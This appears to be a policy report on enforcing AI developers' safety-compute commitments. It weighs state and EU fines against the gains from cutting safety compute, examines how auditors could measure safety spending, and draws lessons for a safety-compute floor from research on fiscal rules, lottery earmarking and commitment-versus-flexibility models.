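Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, order recalls and get access to models. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

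### What a fine costs and what a cut saves

A developer with Anthropic's mid-2026 compute spending of $5.56 billion a quarter would free about $834 million of computing a quarter, or $9.2 million a day, if it moved 15% of its compute from safety to other work. The table shows how long it would take for the value of the freed computing to equal the largest fine for a single violation. The European figure assumes annual turnover of $32.6 billion, twice Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

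| | Announced cut | Silent cut | Largest fine | Time to free that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Legal | Illegal | $1 million | Under 3 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | Legal | Illegal | $3 million for a repeat | About 8 hours |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Legal | Illegal | $3 million for a repeat | About 8 hours |
| European Union | Illegal if too little remains to manage the risks | The same, and probably a breach of the Code | About $1 billion | About 3.5 months |

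An attorney general might count several violations, but even a fine of $1 million for every day of the cut would recover only about a ninth of what the developer gained. A draft federal bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) set that amount as the maximum daily fine per violation. The European fine is much larger, but it depends on the previous year's turnover, so it is smallest relative to the gain for fast-growing companies.

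The comparison uses the cost of the chips, but a developer might gain more or less than that by using them for something else. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and could force the company to hand over internal documents. These consequences probably deter developers more than the state fines do.

### Why a framework might become vaguer

Laws that enforce frameworks give companies a reason to leave numbers out. A developer that promises 20% of its resources to safety and evaluation breaks its framework if it delivers 19%, but if it had promised only "appropriate resources", it could cut the share from 20% to 5% with little legal risk. A company could also write a separate framework for its legal obligations, as OpenAI has done, and leave its most specific promises out of that document.

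Supporters of these laws answer that SB 53 mostly helps by making the least forthcoming companies publish something and by punishing false statements. The law's legislative findings say that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. Supporters also argue that New York's law requires enough detail to give the state's attorney general grounds to reject an empty framework, since failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation. They add that a $1 million fine may be too small to make a company rewrite a document that helps it recruit staff and win customers.

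These answers are reasonable for testing methods, which are hard to describe without some detail, but less convincing for budgets. A developer can explain at length how it tests for biological weapons risk without disclosing how many chip-hours the tests use. A law could fix this by requiring every framework to include a figure for safety compute. The developer would choose the figure and could set it low, but it would be public.

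### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Congress could override all three state laws. SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. But as of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that did so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what the Trump administration has tried instead:

- In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
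- In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Democrat Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The full text of her revision is not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November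 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a new majority will take up the issue in January.

Pre-emption might matter most for laws that states have not yet written. Congress could, for example, bar states from setting a minimum for safety compute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year pre-emption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at the same event that companies need consistent rules in all 50 states. If Congress let stricter state laws stand, it would address Fiefia's objection but provide little of the consistency Schruers wants.

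The White House accord of September 2026 would not prevent either cut in the example, because it is voluntary and does not specify how much compute should go to safety. Its main legal use may be as evidence of deception if a company falsely claims to follow it.

### Suing over a false promise

Older laws against deception apply to a company's false promises even when they appear outside its framework. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. The FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. Someone who pays for a chatbot to write emails may not care whether the company gives safety research 20% of its chips. It would be easier to show that the promise mattered to a hospital or government agency that chose the company for its safety record.

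A developer can also break a promise without having deceived anyone. If it sincerely planned to spend 20% and changed its mind after a rival's release, its original statement was probably not false. A regulator would need evidence that the company never intended to deliver or had no reasonable basis for the promise. Murati's reported remark that OpenAI's compute pledge had never been realistic might help, but it does not establish what the company believed when it made the pledge. A regulator would have an easier case against a company that still claims to be spending 20% after cutting to 5%, because that company is misstating a present fact.

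Securities law protects investors in a similar way. People who sell shares, even in a private company, may not lie about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. An investor who sues for fraud usually has to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the false statement caused a financial loss. If the false statement is in the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public, investors can sue without proving intent, so companies word these filings carefully. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as a single pool, so investors would find it hard to claim later that the company had promised a fixed part of that compute to safety.

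The need to show a loss makes such claims harder to bring over safety spending, because shareholders may welcome a cut that leaves more chips for products, and the share price may fall only after an accident. In 2022, after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's claims that it had misled investors about the plane's safety. A successful claim also leads to penalties or compensation for investors, and does not normally require the company to do the safety work it cut.

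### What an auditor would need to see

All these laws work badly against a developer that cuts its safety budget without saying so if nobody can measure the share of resources that goes to safety and evaluation. An auditor would need at least four kinds of record to measure it.

| Record | What the auditor can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and purchase records | How much computing the developer owns | Rented chips, and what each chip was doing |
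| Cloud bills | How much computing it rents | The purpose of the work |
| Job logs | Which team used how many chips, and for how long | Chips outside the logging system |
| Labels on jobs | The stated purpose of each job | Mistakes and deliberate mislabelling |

The first two records give the total against which the safety share is measured. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Its logs show 15 million chip-hours of work, including 3 million for safety. That is 20% of the logged work but only 14% of the capacity. An auditor who saw only the logs would not know about the other 6.6 million chip-hours, which may have been idle or used on a cluster that the developer left out of the logs.

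The auditor can reduce the work of checking labels by using a random sample. If the auditor picks 400 chip-hours at random and classifies each one correctly, a true share of 5% will usually produce an estimate between 3% and 7%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 20%. The sample should cover the whole period, since a company could move safety jobs into a week it knew the auditor would examine.

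Classification errors are a bigger problem. If the true share is *p*, and the auditor wrongly classifies a fraction *e* of both safety work and other work, the measured share is

measured share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

With an error rate of 10% in classifying work as safety or other, a company that spends 5% of its budget on safety research appears to spend 14%, and one that spends 20% appears to spend 26%. Even a company that did no safety research would appear to spend 10% on it. The errors do not cancel out, because there is far more other work to mislabel as safety than safety work to mislabel as something else. An auditor who knew the error rate could correct for it, but a developer could raise the rate by describing ordinary product work in safety terms.

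Technical methods can help with part of this. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would keep enough information about each training run for inspectors to check that it produced those snapshots, while separate monitoring of chip sales would make it hard to stockpile chips secretly. An auditor could use such a system to catch a developer that falsified its training records. However, Shavit designed it to check the training of large models, and much safety research involves running or examining existing models.

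Automatic classification has a similar limit, because safety research and capability research can look alike to a cloud provider. Two teams might run the same training code on the same chips, one to learn why a model deceives its users and the other to make the model better at long tasks. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to read the research plans, interview the staff and see what each team did with its results.

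## What studies of fiscal rules and earmarked money show

People had some reason to write about the cases so far, so those cases may be unusual. Economists have studied two kinds of budget promise across many more countries and states. A fiscal rule sets a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Earmarking reserves money from a particular source for a stated purpose. This research can sometimes separate the effect of a promise from the good intentions of whoever made it, though neither kind of promise is quite the same as a floor for safety compute.

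### How often EU governments keep their rules

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact has four main fiscal rules, the best known of which limits each country's yearly deficit to 3% of GDP. The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker* compares national budgets with all four, ignoring the exceptions that EU law allows. From 1998 to 2021, average compliance was just over 50%. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland scored about two-thirds or more, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal scored a third or less.

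Governments follow fiscal rules more often when doing so is easy. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80% of member states met the deficit and debt rules because a strong economy had raised their revenues. Far fewer met the rules that correct for booms. The laboratory in the first section's example likewise kept its promise voluntarily in a year without a rival release.

Governments also use whatever tolerance they get. After 2011, a country could miss two of the rules by up to 0.5% of GDP and still count as broadly compliant. The average shortfall then settled at about 0.5%. If a developer promises 20% of its compute but is allowed to deliver 18%, it will probably plan for 18%.

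The EU has since loosened the debt rule. Until 2024, a country with debt above 60% of GDP had to reduce the excess by a twentieth a year, so a country with debt of 140% had to cut its debt by 4 points. Since 2025, the tracker has counted that country as compliant if its debt falls by 1 point. Compliance could therefore rise even if budgets don't improve.

Enforcement has been uneven too. In October 2025 the European Fiscal Board, an advisory body, found that the Commission had relaxed its supervision while the rules were changing, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*. Agence Europe reported that five months later the board complained that the Commission was now applying the rules too mechanically.

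A compliance rate cannot show whether a fiscal rule changed what governments did. A thrifty government may meet a limit it would have met anyway, and a government that exceeds the limit may still have borrowed less because of the rule.

### Whether the rules change budgets

Simple comparisons make fiscal rules look effective. The World Bank (2026) found that emerging and developing economies with fiscal rules were substantially more likely to improve their budgets over several years. Potrafke (2023), in *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, surveyed research on national and local governments and concluded that rules reduce deficits, spending and borrowing costs, and that there is no sign they reduce public investment.

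The main difficulty in measuring the effect of fiscal rules is that governments already inclined to limit deficits are more likely to adopt them. Suppose ten thrifty countries run deficits of 1% of GDP and ten others run deficits of 5%, and only the thrifty ones adopt a rule. Countries with the rule then have deficits 4 percentage points lower, even if the rule did nothing. The bias can also go the other way, if governments adopt rules because their finances are already in trouble.

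Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, combined the results of 30 studies, which on average found that rules restrained budgets. The effect was weaker in studies that accounted for governments choosing their own rules, and there was evidence of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. After adjusting for either problem, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The paper's 2016 version reported that journal articles were more likely than working papers to find a significant restraining effect.

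To separate a rule's effect from the attitude behind it, researchers can look for something that makes a government adopt the rule for other reasons. In *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, Caselli and Reynaud (2019) used neighbouring countries' reforms, which can lead a government to adopt a rule through imitation or peer pressure. In their raw data, covering 142 countries from 1985 to 2015, rules were associated with lower deficits. The link disappeared when they used only the part of adoption that neighbours' reforms could explain. The result was more favourable when they measured rules with an index instead of recording only whether a country had one. The method assumes that neighbours' reforms affect a country's deficit only through its own rules, which may not be true if neighbours also share recessions.

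In Italy, the central government imposed a fiscal rule on municipalities in 1999, then relaxed it in 2001 for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. A town of 4,900 people should be much like one of 5,100, so a difference in their budgets could come from the rule. Mayors' pay also changes at 5,000, so researchers subtract the difference in budgets that existed before 2001.

*Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) re-estimates the effect four years after the change. It finds fairly clear evidence that the rule reduced the "fiscal gap", the narrower measure it targeted, with an estimated reduction nearly three times its standard error. The reduction in the overall deficit was less than a quarter as large and 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The towns may have made more effort to reduce the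 fiscal gap, which the government checked, than to reduce their overall borrowing.

Lehtimäki and Kraemer (2026) are more positive in *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules*. They conclude from about 30 years of data that the EU pact improved average budget balances. One of them works for the European Commission, which helps enforce the pact, but their conclusion is compatible with the poor compliance record, since governments can miss a target and still move towards it.

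The typical fiscal rule probably has a modest effect that researchers struggle to distinguish from zero. The Italian result may be clearer because the national government imposed the rule and the towns could not repeal it. Researchers could not repeat these tests on AI developers because there are too few developers. Even if those that promise the most for safety also spend the most on it, the promises may not have affected their spending.

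### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany wrote a debt brake into its constitution. It limits the federal government's borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year, adjusted for the state of the economy. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, describe how the escape clause became stricter at about the same time. The older rule had allowed extra borrowing whenever there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The new clause requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both the suspension and a repayment plan.

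Germany's parliament suspended the country's constitutional borrowing limit in 2020 because of the pandemic, and again for each of the next three years. The government also tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The Constitutional Court blocked the transfer in November 2023, which left a budget shortfall and contributed to the coalition's collapse a year later. American courts generally leave Congress to enforce its own budget procedures, so the US spending caps had no comparable protection.

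In March 2025 Germany amended the debt brake, mainly to pay for rearmament. The amendment exempts defence spending above 1% of GDP, allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects, and lets the states borrow too. It needed a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The outgoing parliament passed it after the election because its supporters were about to lose that majority.

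The brake was binding for a while, and changing it took an open vote and a deal between rival parties. But its place in the constitution did not keep the rule intact once enough politicians wanted to spend more. The new exemption also covers intelligence services, civil protection and cybersecurity, which gives ministers a reason to relabel other spending as security. The EU has its own escape clause for defence. In a 2026 survey by EU IFIs, a network of national budget watchdogs, members in countries using the clause appeared more worried about debt and deficits than members elsewhere.

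### How protected money replaces other money

Even when a government spends every protected dollar as promised, total spending on the purpose may not rise, because money is *fungible*, meaning that one dollar can replace another. Suppose a state spends $100 million of tax revenue on schools and then starts a lottery that raises $10 million for them. If legislators cut the tax money to $90 million, schools still receive $100 million. All the lottery money goes to schools, but the state now has $10 million of tax revenue to spend on something else.

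In *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker explain why earmarking money for a purpose could either increase or reduce other funding for it. A lottery for schools might make education spending more rewarding for politicians, who then add to it. Or it might convince voters that schools already have enough, making it safer for politicians to move tax money elsewhere.

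*The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) compared states over time. Of the 38 states with lotteries, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools. Between 50 and 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached the schools, and cuts elsewhere offset the rest.

*Does Earmarking Matter?* finds that an earmarked dollar of state lottery profit raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a lottery dollar without an earmark. Economic theory predicts no difference, because states spend far more on education than their lotteries raise, and legislators could therefore cancel the effect of an earmark by adjusting the rest of the budget.

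Lottery money earmarked for universities had less encouraging effects. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* describes a study of all 50 states from 1990 to 2009 and notes that few safeguards prevent states from using lottery money to replace ordinary university funding. Bell, Wehde and Stucky, in *Supplement or Supplant?*, report a slight increase in overall funding and a large increase in merit-based scholarships, but a fall in need-based aid.

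An AI developer could do the same with a compute floor. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips. Its central safety team uses 120, and its product teams use another 80 to study and test the safety of their own models. The laboratory then promises that its central safety team will always have at least 20% of the chips, or 200.

| Chips used for safety | Before the floor | If the laboratory offsets all of it | If it offsets 30% to 50% |
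|---|---|---|---|
| Central safety team | 120 | 200 | 200 |
| Product teams | 80 | 0 | 40 to 56 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** | **240 to 256** |

In the middle case, the laboratory gives the central team 80 more chips and withdraws all safety work from its product teams. This meets the floor in full but leaves the total unchanged. Safety may even suffer, because the people who know each product best no longer test it. The last column applies the range that Evans and Zhang found for lotteries, though laboratories may behave differently from state legislatures.

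The floor could instead cover safety work anywhere in the laboratory. The laboratory would then gain nothing by moving work between teams, but it could more easily relabel product work as safety work. Alternatively, the floor could stay narrow and product teams could be forbidden from reducing their own safety work, but an auditor would then have to check both.

### How tight a floor should be

As the first section noted, a firm floor prevents some good cuts along with the bad ones. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem for a saver who expects to be tempted to overspend. The paper finds that the best rule includes a minimum level of savings. Under a condition on how likely different needs are, that minimum is the only requirement, and the saver can freely save more.

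In their model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. Before the choice, the person wants to maximise the average of θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*). *U* and *W* are the benefits of spending and saving, and θ is how much spending will matter, which the person learns only later. When the time comes, the person instead maximises θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), where β is less than 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend now. Nobody else can observe θ, so a rule can't prescribe the right choice for each value of θ.

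For a laboratory, *k* could be safety compute, *c* the compute for everything else, and θ the value of that other work, which is high after a rival's release. In an invented example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8, so when the laboratory allocates compute it values safety at 80% of what it did in advance. If benefits are logarithmic and safety has a quarter of the weight of other work, the best floor for safety is 16.7% of total compute.

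| Value of other work (θ) | Safety share the laboratory wanted in advance | Share it chooses without a rule | Share with the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 0.75 | 25.0% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 1.0 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.25 | 16.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 16.7% |

A laboratory that sees θ = 1.4 acts like an untempted one that sees 1.4/0.8 = 1.75. But θ can't be higher than 1.5, so no possible value of θ could justify the share it wants. The same is true whenever θ is above 1.2. Letting the laboratory choose in those cases only lets it cut too much, so the rule should set the same share for all of them. Below 1.2, an outsider can't tell a tempted laboratory from an untempted one with a more urgent need, so flexibility has some value.

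The best floor starts to bind a little earlier, at θ = 1, because stopping bad cuts is still worth more there than allowing good ones. If θ* is the point where the floor starts to bind, it satisfies

θ*/β = the average of θ over all cases above θ*

In the example, both sides equal 1.25. In advance, the laboratory had wanted 16.7% at that value, so the floor is right for the average case in which it binds. It is too low when θ is 1 and too high when θ is 1.5.

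The floor is also lower than the 20% the laboratory wanted in a normal year. A developer that barely trusts itself should give up nearly all its flexibility. If β fell to 0.6, the best floor would rise to 18.9%. At 0.5 or below, it would be 20% and the laboratory would never choose to spend more, so the floor would work as a fixed share.

A floor alone is best only if higher values of θ do not become unlikely too quickly. This condition always holds when all values are equally likely, as in the example. Otherwise, the rule should also ban some choices in the middle, for example by allowing 18% or 25% but nothing in between. A laboratory that wanted 21% would then have to choose 18% or 25%, and the ban helps if enough laboratories choose 25%.

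Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the original paper's other results. They showed that the best rule sometimes includes "money burning", or making the tempted person waste some resources, even when the need is greatest. Under such a rule, a laboratory that used more chips for its products might have to leave others idle.

### When an escape clause does better

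The floor in the example is furthest from the right share in a real emergency, when θ is 1.5 and the laboratory must give safety 16.7% instead of 14.3%. An outsider who could verify the emergency could allow the lower share. Halac and Yared added this kind of audit to a similar model and found that if auditing is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The decision-maker can choose freely within the limit or ask for an audit and get the choice that the verified facts justify.

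An escape clause also allows a stricter limit in the remaining cases. In the example, an auditor could approve a lower share only when θ is above 1.25, and set it at the level the laboratory would have wanted in advance. The floor would then no longer have to suit the most urgent quarter of cases, so the best floor for the rest would rise from 16.7% to 19.4%. A laboratory with a θ of 1.25 or less couldn't use the clause, because the audit would show that it didn't qualify.

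When audits cost more, the best rule may save money by auditing only moderate requests and approving the largest unchecked. But the rule-maker must then stick to allowances that are plainly wrong once the facts are known. Halac and Yared found that if the rule-maker can't commit to that, an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

Trade agreements already work roughly this way. Governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap but must verify their circumstances before exceeding it (Beshkar and Bond 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*). Germany's debt brake has a weaker check, because the parliamentary majority that approves a suspension usually supports the government asking for it. California requires a two-thirds vote to suspend school funding, which makes agreement harder but does not verify that circumstances justify the suspension. Under OpenAI's clause on rivals'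 models that lack safeguards, OpenAI does the verification itself.

### Which assumptions fit safety compute

The basic conflict fits AI developers well. A developer is tempted mainly in one direction, away from safety, and it usually knows more than outsiders about what its chips could do elsewhere. Amador and colleagues also applied their result to citizens who restrict a government that is biased towards spending, so the rule-maker can be someone other than the tempted party, and a regulator could set the floor for a laboratory.

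The model assumes that the rule will hold. A saver can put money into an account that stays locked, but a company that writes its own floor can delete it, so the result can be used to set the level of a floor only if someone else can enforce it. The model also assumes that everyone can measure savings accurately. If a laboratory can relabel product work as safety work, a floor of 16.7% might result in actual safety spending of only 10%.

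It is harder to know whether the urgency of other uses of the chips has an upper limit. The argument for a floor depends on such a limit, because the limit determines which cuts no news could justify. Amador and colleagues found that full flexibility was best for some distributions with no upper limit. A developer might need most of its chips for a few weeks to investigate a security breach, and that possibility is a reason to include an audited escape clause.

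The basic model also has only one choice. The result extends to several periods if each period's news is unrelated to the last, but a rival's lead can last for years. In an earlier paper, Halac and Yared found that when shocks to government budgets last, the best rule depends on what has already happened. A floor for safety compute might similarly need different levels after a quiet year and after a rival's release, and the laboratory should not choose which level applies.
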